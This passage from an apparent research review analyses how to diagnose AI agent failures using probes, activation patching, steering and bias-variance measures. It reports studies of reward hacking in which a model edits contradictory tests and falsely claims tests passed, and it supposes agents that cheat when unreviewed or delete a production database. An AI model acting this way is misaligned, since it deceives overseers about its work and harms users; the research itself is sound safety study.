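R compares an agent's action with preferences researchers inferred from its actions. If the agent consistently pursues a wrong goal, the inferred preferences will reflect that goal and R will be small. An agent that always headed for the key and ignored the exit could score as well as one that did exactly what its user wanted. A large R is ambiguous because it may come from an execution failure, a misread belief or a poor estimate of the agent's preferences.

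The estimate of the values was poor. The fitted function predicted 29.2% of held-out actions without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning. With four possible moves, random guessing would get 25%, and always predicting the most common move might do better. In a subset of 95 runs, Okcu and colleagues also checked which move the model preferred at many points during its reasoning, and 76.7% of the time that move was on a shortest path to the current objective. Unless several routes are often equally short, predicting a shortest-path move would probably match the agent's actions more often than the fitted values do. Part of R may therefore come from the function's poor fit to the agent rather than from the agent's failure to act on its beliefs.

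To test whether the activations contained too little information for any value function to work, the researchers fitted the same kind of function to the moves of a planner that always takes a shortest path. In a separate experiment in a four-room grid, changing only the labels from the agent's moves to the planner's raised test accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. The researchers infer that the activations contain a clearer ranking of the right moves than the agent's behaviour shows.

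This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the agent knew the right moves. The main grid has only 142 states, each with 8,640 activation values, so a linear function can give each state almost any value. The researchers withheld some of the states in which the agent chose a move, but the neighbouring states it could move to may still have appeared in training as neighbours of other states. If the four-room experiment had a similar design, its activations may have served mainly to tell the states apart. The 96.0% would then mean that a shortest-path planner ranks states consistently, and the 45.4% would mean that the agent did not.

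The planner's values are still useful, because they represent the intended objective. Researchers could calculate R a second time with these values and compare the results. If the probes read the agent's beliefs accurately and the fitted values predict its actions well, each kind of failure should produce the following pattern:

| Failure | R with values fitted to the agent | R with the planner's values |
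|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge: acts on a false belief | Small | Small |
| Goal mismatch: consistently pursues another goal | Small | Large |
| Execution failure: repeats the same mistake | Small | Large |
| Execution failure: makes occasional random slips | Larger | Larger |

Okcu and colleagues computed R only with the values fitted to the agent. Even computing both versions would not distinguish a wrong goal from a mistake the agent always repeats, because inverse reinforcement learning treats such a mistake as a preference.

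Changing the layout could help distinguish a goal from a memorized route. The main grid never changed, so heading for the exit and following a memorized route led to the same moves. Researchers could remove the door, which would make the key useless, and then block the usual route to the key. An agent that wants the key should find a detour, while one that repeats a habit should get stuck or ignore the key. If a value function fitted to the original grid has captured the agent's goal, it should also predict the detour.

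Some of the clearest failures in the study could be identified without a value function. In three decisions, the model moved into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the square was blocked. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it was, so it is hard to think of a goal that would explain the move. These may be execution failures, or the model may have retrieved the fact only when the question drew attention to it.

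Asking the model directly also revealed facts that the probes missed. In 15 states, the model correctly answered whether each neighbouring square was blocked. The probes' accuracy on the same question ranged from 73% to 100%, depending on the direction and on whether the model had finished reasoning. A probe's failure to find a fact is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

During reasoning, the model's preferred move often changed while its reports about the grid stayed the same. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move coincided with a change in the correctness of any of the six reported facts. The preference switched from an optimal move to a worse one in 161 cases, and all six reports were correct in 66 of them. The six facts covered the key, the door and the four neighbouring squares, so the model could still have been wrong about the route beyond them.

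### A probe that outperformed the model's answers

What a probe can decode from a model can differ greatly from what the model does. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, could recognize patients who needed urgent attention. Doctors had labelled 144 of the 400 cases as hazards. The model's answers identified 65 of these, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

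Basu and colleagues get a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour by subtracting the model's sensitivity (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%), but the two measure different things. Sensitivity is the share of hazards caught at one alarm threshold, while AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds. A fairer comparison would set the probe to the model's false-alarm rate, 15.6% of harmless cases, and count how many hazards it caught. The probe would probably still do much better, but the difference would not be 53 points.

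The probe may also have had some help from the mix of cases. A doctor wrote half of them, and the other half were real messages from patients. The written cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that recognized only where a case came from, and knew nothing about medicine, would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}+\frac12\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256}+\frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right)\approx 0.83.$$

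This does not account for the full 98.2%, but it is much closer than the usual baseline of 50%. Calculating the AUROC separately for written cases and real messages would remove this advantage.

The model's 45.1% may also understate what it recognized. A program searched the answers for words suggesting an emergency or urgency, but the hazards included privacy concerns and problems with taking prescriptions, which a good answer might address without such words. Similarly, in the poker study, extracting decisions from free text made a knowing-doing gap look larger than it was.

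Even a perfectly fair comparison would not settle whether the model knew that a case was hazardous. The probe was trained on the doctors' labels, so it learned both to find relevant information in the activations and to decide what counted as a hazard. The model had no such training on these cases. It might represent a patient's symptoms and medicines accurately but not know that the combination is dangerous, whereas the probe would have learned this from the labels.

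Studies that rely on written reasoning avoid this problem, because the model itself has to produce the right answer. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a much smaller gap in cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1–9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. The models and tasks differ from those in the triage study, so the figures are not directly comparable. A model can also mention a step without concluding that it is right.

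### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe's reading predicts what a model will do. They gave small language models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 to it or multiplying it by 10. They then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish conversations containing an error from those without one.

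The probe detected errors with an AUROC above 0.98 across four models, one of which was tested both with and without extended reasoning. But its score did not predict whether an error would make the model's final answer wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). The four versions without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their answers.

The researchers tested for simple explanations of the detection result. Keeping all versions of each problem in either the training data or the test data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When they left one type of error out of training, the probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, so the probe had learned something more general than five separate patterns.

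The probe may still have picked up a surface pattern. Most of the signal was already present after the network's first layer, which is early for a model to have checked a calculation. If correct answers in the generated problems tend to be round numbers, for instance, several kinds of error would make them less round. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that features such as digits and length can be related to the label. A probe could use such a feature to detect an error that the model hadn't recognized.

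The result for predicting failure also has limits. The researchers trained the probe to detect errors, not to predict wrong answers, so another probe might find information about failure in the same activations. They also had few failures to predict, because they counted a failure only if the model solved the clean problem and got the corrupted version wrong, and the models solved just 23–31% of the clean problems. The published percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, which would allow at most about 27 failures per model. The five estimates are therefore imprecise, although all are close to chance.

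Even if the models detected the wrong answers, they may have treated them as settled and continued because the prompts presented them as the models' own. This study is therefore not clear evidence of an execution failure. Asking the model to check each earlier answer before continuing would show whether it could use the information the probe detected.

### Having the facts without having the answer

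In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) measured separately whether models know the relevant facts and whether they know what to do with them. They gave vision-language models, which take both images and text, a set of cards with prices, weights, colours, types and compatibility rules. The models had to choose three cards that satisfied all the constraints. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from single cards but found a valid combination in only 19.75% of problems with eight cards. Only one of the 56 possible combinations was valid, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time.

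Misreading the images explains only part of this. When the researchers supplied the same facts as text, Gemma-3-27B still solved only 33.5% of the problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the right cards 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them individually, but it chose a valid combination in only 12.25% of problems.

For four of the models, the researchers then trained two kinds of linear probe on activations from just before the answer. One predicted whether a particular card belonged to the solution. With eight cards shown as images, its average AUROC was 0.69–0.73, depending on the model. The other predicted whether the model would answer correctly and reached only 0.52–0.61. The probes were therefore better at decoding parts of the solution than at predicting whether the model would find it.

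An AUROC of about 0.7 for individual cards does not mean that the model had solved the problem and then failed to give the answer. A cheap, light card fits within more budgets, so a probe might do fairly well from price and weight alone. Choosing the most likely cards one at a time may also produce a set that breaks a constraint. Dai and colleagues warn that a probe can exploit information that the model does not use successfully, and they do not claim that the models had already found the solution. In most of these failures, the model had all the facts but apparently had not worked out the right answer.

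### Separate probes for need and action

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, used one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They defined need by the model's own ability, so a small language model needed a tool for a question if it failed at least once in ten attempts without one. By this measure, four models made the wrong choice about using a calculator in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems.

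In most of the mismatches, the probe read the need correctly but the model's action did not match it. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. In the later layers, at the last token of the prompt, the two probes also relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so a change along one direction hardly alters the other probe's reading. This would fit a model that represents difficulty without linking it to a tool call.

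But a probe trained on the model's failures may detect only that a problem has long numbers, which a model can represent without judging that it needs help. Some of the mismatches may also not be errors from the user's point of view. For Qwen3-8B, 1,526 of the 1,666 mismatches in arithmetic were calculator calls on problems it could already solve, and a user might welcome the extra check. If the model was trying to be sure of its answer, its actions suited its goal, and the researchers were measuring them against a different goal.

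### Whose goal a probe has found

All these probes were trained on labels that researchers supplied, and the labels limit what a successful probe can show. In the grid worlds, the goal label was the square marked G in the prompt. A probe that finds this square shows that the model represents where it was instructed to go, but it could find the same square in a model that was heading for the key. Similarly, a probe might detect the user's wish to keep a database in an agent that is about to delete it.

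If the user's objective and the agent's objective always coincide in the probe's training data, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, the probe may learn to detect either one. Researchers could separate them by adding another character to the prompt who wants to reach a different square. If the probe responded to both squares, it would be detecting any character's goal rather than the agent's in particular. A probe for a goal the agent has adopted should respond only to the agent's target and should keep predicting the agent's moves when they depart from the instructions, for example when the agent goes after a useless key.

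Even that probe could be reading a by-product of the decision. Goel and colleagues limit their claim to "decodability, not causation", and the same limit applies to any result based only on reading activations. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) points to methods that test whether a network uses what a probe finds. One method, concept erasure, removes specific information from the activations. If an agent still heads for the same square after researchers erase the square's location, it did not need the representation the probe found, though it may have used another copy elsewhere in the network.

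## Changing text or activations to see what controls the action

Researchers can also replace information in an agent's activations, rather than erase it, and see whether the action changes to match. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they might save an agent's activations on a grid where the goal is to its left, then run the agent on a grid where the goal is to its right and overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones. If the agent now goes left, the copied activations carried something that affects its choice.

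In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the network, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often calculate v by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other.

Patching and steering can each change an action just by disrupting the network, so both need controls. For patching, researchers can copy activations from a different run that calls for the same action, which should leave the action unchanged. For steering, they can add a random direction of the same length, or a meaningful direction unrelated to the task. They should count how often the action changes to the intended one separately from how often it changes at all. They should also check that the agent can still do other things.

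### Editing the cheese in a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, applied both methods to one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During its training, the cheese was always in the upper right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and the upper right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A simple model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the agent pursues both targets and that the layout affects which one it chooses.

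About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked through them and found 11 with high values near the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action where the two routes diverged. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry other information that affects the action.

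An earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner et al., 2023), also reports trying this with 11 channels that did not seem to track the cheese. Replacing those changed the action probabilities by 0.60% on average when the cheese was in the same place and 0.54% when it was not. For the cheese channels, the figures were 0.88% and 1.26%. The location of the cheese therefore mattered only for the cheese channels, but the effect was small and weaker than Turner would have expected.

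When the researchers set just one of 32,768 activations to a high value, the agent often went to the part of the maze matching that activation's position and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the upper right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in some other way.

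These edits show that the channels affect where the agent goes, but not that they represent a goal. A reader of the blog post suggested that they might instead encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as a false address can send someone who wants coffee to a different street.

The steering results are open to the same objection. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the vector made no difference. An edit that changed the goal should make the agent stop pursuing the cheese while the agent's channels still mark where the cheese is.

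A vector for the upper right corner comes closer to changing only the agent's preference, because there is no object in the corner for the agent to see or miss. Adding this vector drew the agent further into the corner. But the researchers made it by comparing a maze with a version that extended higher up, so it may also have changed how the agent perceived the maze.

### Text edits and activation edits in grid worlds

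Researchers can also intervene on a language-model agent by editing the reasoning it has written so far. Okcu and colleagues stopped GPT-OSS-20B partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that, after another look at the grid, its second-choice move was correct. They then made it choose immediately.

The model switched to the suggested move less often when it had given a higher probability to the move it would eventually have made. It switched in every case where that probability was below 0.7, in 92.5% of cases between 0.7 and 0.85, in 90.0% between 0.85 and 0.95, and in 62.5% above 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time, so adding text alone does not explain the effect.

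However, the neutral sentence did not name a move, so the model may have repeated the last move mentioned rather than been persuaded by the claim. A sentence that names the second-choice move without recommending it would help distinguish these explanations. The model also had to answer straight away, so it could not check the claim. An agent that kept reasoning might have gone back to its original choice.

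The researchers also gave the model the prompt from one decision followed by part of its reasoning from another. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13–0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. This shows that the reasoning text influences the choice, but not how. The borrowed reasoning may have given the model a false belief about where it was, or a plan to follow.

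Activation edits had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another run, in the best layer tested, produced the other run's move in 20.8% of cases and changed the move at all in 25.0%. Most changes were to the intended move, which suggests that the copied activations carried information about it. Skipping part of one layer, which didn't target any particular move, changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases, so counting all changes would be a poor measure of control.

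Arghal and colleagues had patched the same model on 7 × 7 grids. They used pairs of grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, so that no move was optimal in both, and kept only pairs where the model had originally chosen well. Copying activations at one layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, whether they patched the tokens for the grid or those just before or after the reasoning. Patching the grid tokens or the token just before the answer did change the action when they patched every layer at once. In a control where both runs called for the same action, patching left it unchanged all 144 times.

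The successful patches give little evidence about where the model makes its decision, because replacing the grid tokens' activations at every layer is close to giving the model a different grid, and replacing the activations at every layer just before the answer is close to copying the finished decision.

### Why a failed edit proves little

It is tempting to conclude from the 0 of 456 that the model did not use the information in the edited activations. But it may hold several copies. Suppose a network stores "left" as −1 and "right" as +1 in three places, and goes right if

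$$s_1+s_2+s_3>0.$$

If all three copies are +1, changing one to −1 leaves a total of 1, and the agent still goes right. Changing all three makes it go left. An experimenter who changed one copy at a time would see no effect on the action, even though the network uses every copy.

An edit can also come too late, after attention has already copied the information to other tokens at an earlier layer. It can be too weak, or its direction may correlate with a decision without helping to cause it. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the probe predicted how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. They also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they could not check that their method could change its moves. They acknowledge that the model may still use the information despite their results.

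Researchers can learn more from a failed edit if they first find another edit at the same place that does control the action. If changing another signal there reliably changes the action but changing the signal of interest does not, the editing method is less likely to be the reason the edit failed.

### A belief and a decision that came apart

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave agents a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. The agents had to act on an item or ask a question. Each request appeared with two lists, one where only one item fitted and one where the request was ambiguous. A rule-based program stood in for a human supervisor and flagged unnecessary questions, and human judges largely agreed with its decisions.

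The experiment needed models that sometimes asked about clear requests and sometimes acted on them, which left five of the thirteen the researchers considered. For each one, they trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to ask and another to predict whether the request was ambiguous. Both read the activations at the last token before the reply. Each probe gave a direction d, and the researchers set the activations to a chosen value c along it:

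$$h' = h + (c-d\cdot h)\,d,$$

where d has length 1. For the smaller edit of the decision, c was the average value when the model acted. The larger edit went beyond that by the difference between the averages for asking and acting. If those averages were 5 and 1, for instance, the smaller edit would set the value to 1 and the larger one to −3.

| Model | Needless questions tested | Became actions after the smaller edit | Became actions after the larger edit |
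|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74 | 20% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 75% | 100% |

Edits along random directions changed none of these decisions, but this control is weak. The averages for asking and acting are almost the same along a random direction, so the procedure barely moved the activations. The researchers also tested random directions only with the smaller edit. The edited models' complete replies are better evidence. Qwen acted on the correct item in 95% of cases, which would be unlikely if the edit had merely disrupted it.

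The direction that best predicts a decision may not be the best one for changing it. In Gemma, the smaller edit turned nine of the 76 questions into actions. The same procedure changed all 76 when it used a direction calculated from instructions to always ask or never ask.

The ambiguity signal had much less effect. In four of the five models, the probe classified the requests behind needless questions as clear, much like those the models acted on. The researchers edited this signal in two of the four, Qwen and gemma. Making requests look even clearer stopped at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Making clear requests look ambiguous produced no questions in 13 attempts with Qwen and one in 12 with gemma. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that these models know the request is clear and ask anyway.

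The conclusion goes slightly beyond what the edits show, because the models could hold the same belief elsewhere. But Qwen's behaviour gives it some independent support. Qwen asked questions about roughly 84% of clear requests in one set of episodes and 93% of ambiguous requests in another, so ambiguity seems to have had little influence, by any route, on whether it asked.

Phi-4, by contrast, asked only about a third of the time when the request was clear, and when it did ask, the probe placed the request much closer to the boundary with "ambiguous". Phi-4 may have asked partly because it was less sure, which would mean it lacked knowledge. Editing the decision still turned all 24 of its questions into actions, so pushing an agent into the right action does not tell us why it was about to take the wrong one.

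Even for the other four models, asking a question despite knowing that the request is clear could be an execution failure or a goal mismatch. The model might put avoiding mistakes ahead of saving the user's time. As with GPT-6.1 Sol's needless messages to customers, researchers could check whether the models ask less often when actions are easy to undo.

The researchers also used the two probes together, editing Qwen's decision only when one probe classified the request as clear and the other predicted that Qwen would ask a question. Across three tests of 200 episodes, this cut failures from 86–95 to 16–24, though Qwen acted on a few more of the ambiguous requests. Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions did not help, and slightly increased how often the simulated supervisor had to intervene.

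Text is still worth checking first. Zavattari and colleagues had originally planned to study agents that repeated a question the user had already answered, which three models did 45–67% of the time. The problem disappeared when the prompt showed the agent its earlier question, so the cause was missing information about the conversation rather than a fault in the model.

### A state that builds up before cheating

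Some internal signals influence an agent's actions without corresponding neatly to a belief or a decision. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a state that might make reward hacking more likely. They had three models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or reviving a sourdough starter, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They subtracted the average activations for the stories that went well from those for the stories that went badly, and removed patterns common in neutral dialogue.

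The resulting "task badness" signal rose as the researchers increased the number of times they told a model its code had failed, levelling off after about ten failures. It did not rise in the same way when they increased the number of seconds the message said the test had taken.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In the ten turns before Qwen first edited the tests, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It hardly changed in runs without cheating. However, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the typical level for cheating at some point, so there was no level at which cheating became inevitable. After Qwen cheated, the signal fell almost to its level in runs on a solvable task.

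Steering against this direction reduced cheating:

| Strength of steering (α) | Runs with cheating |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 97% |
| −0.125 | 83% |
| −0.25 | 39% |
| −0.375 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0% |

On another task, where Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, adding the task badness direction at a strength of 0.25 raised the rate to 87%. On the first task, a random direction at −0.25 had no effect. A direction for nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, lowered cheating from 97% to 83%, a much smaller effect than that of task badness.

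The 0% cheating rate at the strongest setting is misleading. In 13 of 20 runs there, Qwen repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even just after a message saying they had failed. Cheating would serve no purpose if Qwen mistook the failure for success. Problems had already begun at −0.375. Among runs without cheating, Qwen pointed out the contradiction in 99% of its replies to a rejection at −0.25, but in only 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. A standard test of general ability might miss these problems, because Qwen still solved the possible version of the task every time at −0.5.

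The results for GPT-OSS-20B were less clear. The researchers gave it difficult but solvable problems and a forbidden function that returned the answer. Task badness was higher when the model cheated than when it solved the problem honestly, but it was also high when the model failed honestly, so it could not be used to predict which failing runs would involve cheating. Subtracting it still reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, while adding it did not increase cheating. A signal can affect how often an agent cheats without being a way to identify the runs in which the agent cheats. It may be that all failing runs have a similar level of the signal and another factor determines which of them end in cheating.

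Steering Gemma-4-31B could raise or lower its cheating rate on an impossible task, but made no difference on another task, where the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions for that second task left unclear whether opening the competitor's file was allowed. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness affects only cheating that the model recognizes as cheating. This explanation fits the result, but a single task is weak evidence for it.

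### Goal, pressure or neither

Task badness does not look like a goal, because it does not pick out an outcome for the agent to pursue. Adding it made Qwen abandon honest attempts sooner, but Qwen cheated in the same way as before, by editing the test and claiming to correct a typo. Whether it is a pressure that interferes with execution depends on what the agent was trying to do. Suppose the agent gains V from passing the tests, thinks it has a probability p of passing honestly, and counts breaking the rule as a cost c. It will cheat if

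$$V-c>pV, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)V>c.$$

Failures may lower p enough to make cheating worthwhile. In that case, the signal is part of the agent's belief about its progress, and the fault is that the agent's goal gives the rule too little weight. Alternatively, the signal may temporarily lower c, so that an agent that normally cares about the rule breaks it under pressure, which would be closer to an execution failure.

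At −0.25, Qwen still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, which suggests that p stayed close to zero and that steering changed the balance between V and c. But in runs where it didn't cheat, Qwen kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit, which makes little sense if no fix could work. Steering had replaced cheating with a different gap between what the agent said and did. The benchmark's intended response was to report the contradiction.

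On this evidence, task badness is best described as an assessment of progress combined with something like a mood. It shifts the balance between goals the agent already has, rather than being a goal itself or simply a pressure on execution. When the researchers split the direction into these two parts and steered against each at the same strength, steering against the mood part reduced cheating to 33%, and steering against the progress part reduced it to 70%. The steering was about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before cheating, so the natural signal probably accounts for only some of the cheating.

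### What each intervention should change

An edit is more useful for diagnosis if researchers predict its other effects as well as the next action. A change to a belief should alter the agent's answers about the relevant facts and every plan that depends on them. For example, an agent that now believes the key is in another corner should report the new position and walk there, but only when it needs the key. A change to the goal should send the agent somewhere else without changing those answers, including in layouts the researchers did not use to find the edit. A change to action selection should alter the move without changing the agent's beliefs or goal.

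If the edits work as intended, the three kinds of failure should respond differently:

| Intervention | Missing knowledge | Goal mismatch | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the relevant belief | Starts acting correctly | Still pursues the wrong goal | Little change |
| Replace the goal with the intended one | Makes the same mistake | Starts acting correctly | Little change |
| Push the agent into the right action once | Acts on the false belief again | Returns to the wrong goal | Continues towards the intended goal, unless the fault recurs |

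The last row depends on what happens after the edit. Suppose researchers steer the storage agent away from deleting the production database and towards compressing old logs, but the disk is still nearly full. If the agent thinks the database is an old backup, or cares only about free space, it will probably try to delete the database on the next turn. Telling it what the folder contains should stop it if it was mistaken about the database, but not if it cares only about free space. If it had meant to keep the database and made a single slip, it should keep looking for other files to remove.

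A slip that recurs every turn is harder to diagnose, because the agent will also go back to the deletion. Researchers would then need an edit that replaces the agent's goal, and evidence that the edit did not just push it into a different action. They could apply the same edit where the intended goal requires a different action, such as on a server where the database is obsolete and the user needs the logs. If the edit replaced the goal, the agent should now keep the logs and delete the database, but if it only discouraged deleting databases, the agent would leave the database in place.

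## Patterns across many failures in tests and in real use

Researchers need access to the model and a task they can rerun to edit an agent's activations. They can also collect many failures and look for a pattern. They might expect an agent with a wrong goal to fail in the same direction every time, and an agent that merely slips to fail differently each time. One group has based a measure on this expectation, and others have sorted failed runs and real conversations by type.

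### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable systems will fail by pursuing an unintended goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually apply these terms to a model they retrain many times. Here the model stays fixed, and the randomness comes from how it samples its text and, on some tests, from the worked examples in the prompt. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question.

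They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a set of questions i, it is

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}.$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent part.

One version of the test writes each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and takes the squared distance from the correct list. A right answer scores 0. A wrong one scores 2, because two entries differ. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct:

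| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| B 90% of the time, A 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| B, C and D 30% each, A 10% | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |
| B 10% of the time, A 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The first two models are wrong equally often, but the second has a higher error-incoherence score because it spreads its mistakes over three options. The third model makes only one kind of mistake, yet it has the highest score. If a model chooses one particular wrong option with probability p and is otherwise right, its error is 2p and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p, which is how often it is right. A model's error-incoherence can therefore rise as the model improves.

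The main results use a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which strengthens this effect when models answer with a single letter. On that measure, a model that chose A 60% of the time and B 40% would have an error-incoherence of almost 100%.

The score for a set of questions depends on how the errors are spread across them. Two models can both be right 90% of the time on ten questions and score very differently. A model that always gets the same question wrong in the same way scores 0%. A model that gets every question wrong one time in ten, always with the same wrong option, scores 90%. The first model probably lacks one piece of knowledge, and neither score gives any information about the models' goals.

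### Reasoning length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the difficulty may explain the incoherence rather than the length.

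A second comparison controls for question difficulty by splitting the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning for that question. The half with more reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence. The two halves were about equally accurate, so the link between accuracy and incoherence cannot explain the difference.

Yet telling models to reason for longer did not have the same effect. Larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps models both reason for longer and vary more when they are unsure of an answer, in which case the longer reasoning doesn't cause the variation. The researchers did not test for a mechanism, but they suggest that small variations build up over a long run unless something corrects them. When they averaged o4-mini's answers in groups, the variance fell in proportion to the size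 of the group and the bias stayed the same. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were somewhat less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy.

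In a more artificial experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue it over many steps. However, each network had only one objective to learn, so the experiment did not include the ambiguity that misled the CoinRun agent.

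Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also state an important limit. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because the training objective departs from what the designers intended:

$$\text{Bias}=\text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}.$$

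The first term is the model's departure and the second is the designers' mistake. The researchers believe the second term was negligible in their tasks. But reward hacking comes largely from designers' mistakes, so models that answer science questions inconsistently may still exploit a faulty reward very consistently. Hägele and colleagues share this worry. They expect the second term to dominate where training objectives are poor, because better models will shrink the other terms, and they conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

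### Why consistency does not identify a goal

A consistent error can be an execution failure, as Gemma2's habit of leaving bandit buttons untried may have been.

A wrong goal can also produce scattered results. Hägele and colleagues score a programming task by comparing the list of unit tests the agent's code passes with a perfect list. Suppose an agent wants to do as little work as possible and passes a random five of the ten tests on each run. Its average error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias and 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. If it had the same goal but skipped the same five tests every time, the figure would be 0%.

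A goal that depends on context causes a similar problem. An agent might fix code honestly when it expects a human to review the changes and cheat when it does not. Pooling the two situations makes it look erratic, even if anyone who knew about the review could predict what it would do. Variance can be separated by context c:

$$\text{Var}(f)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}(f\mid c)\big]+\text{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid c]\big).$$

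The variance in an agent's behaviour can be split into variance within a single context and variance between contexts. An agent whose goal depended on context in an orderly way would vary mostly between contexts. Hägele and colleagues' multiple-choice tests would allow a rough estimate of this split, because they used ten sets of worked examples per question and collected three answers with each. If most of the variance remained within contexts, it would be hard to attribute the errors to a goal that favours one particular outcome. The agent could still be indifferent between several bad outcomes, like the agent that skips a random half of the tests.

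### Submitting work despite signs that it is wrong

Sorting failures by cause requires someone to read the runs. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* for coding agents that needed to ask for help. Annotators took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and introduced three to five gaps into each. Some gaps were missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops", and others were ambiguities or contradictions. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps.

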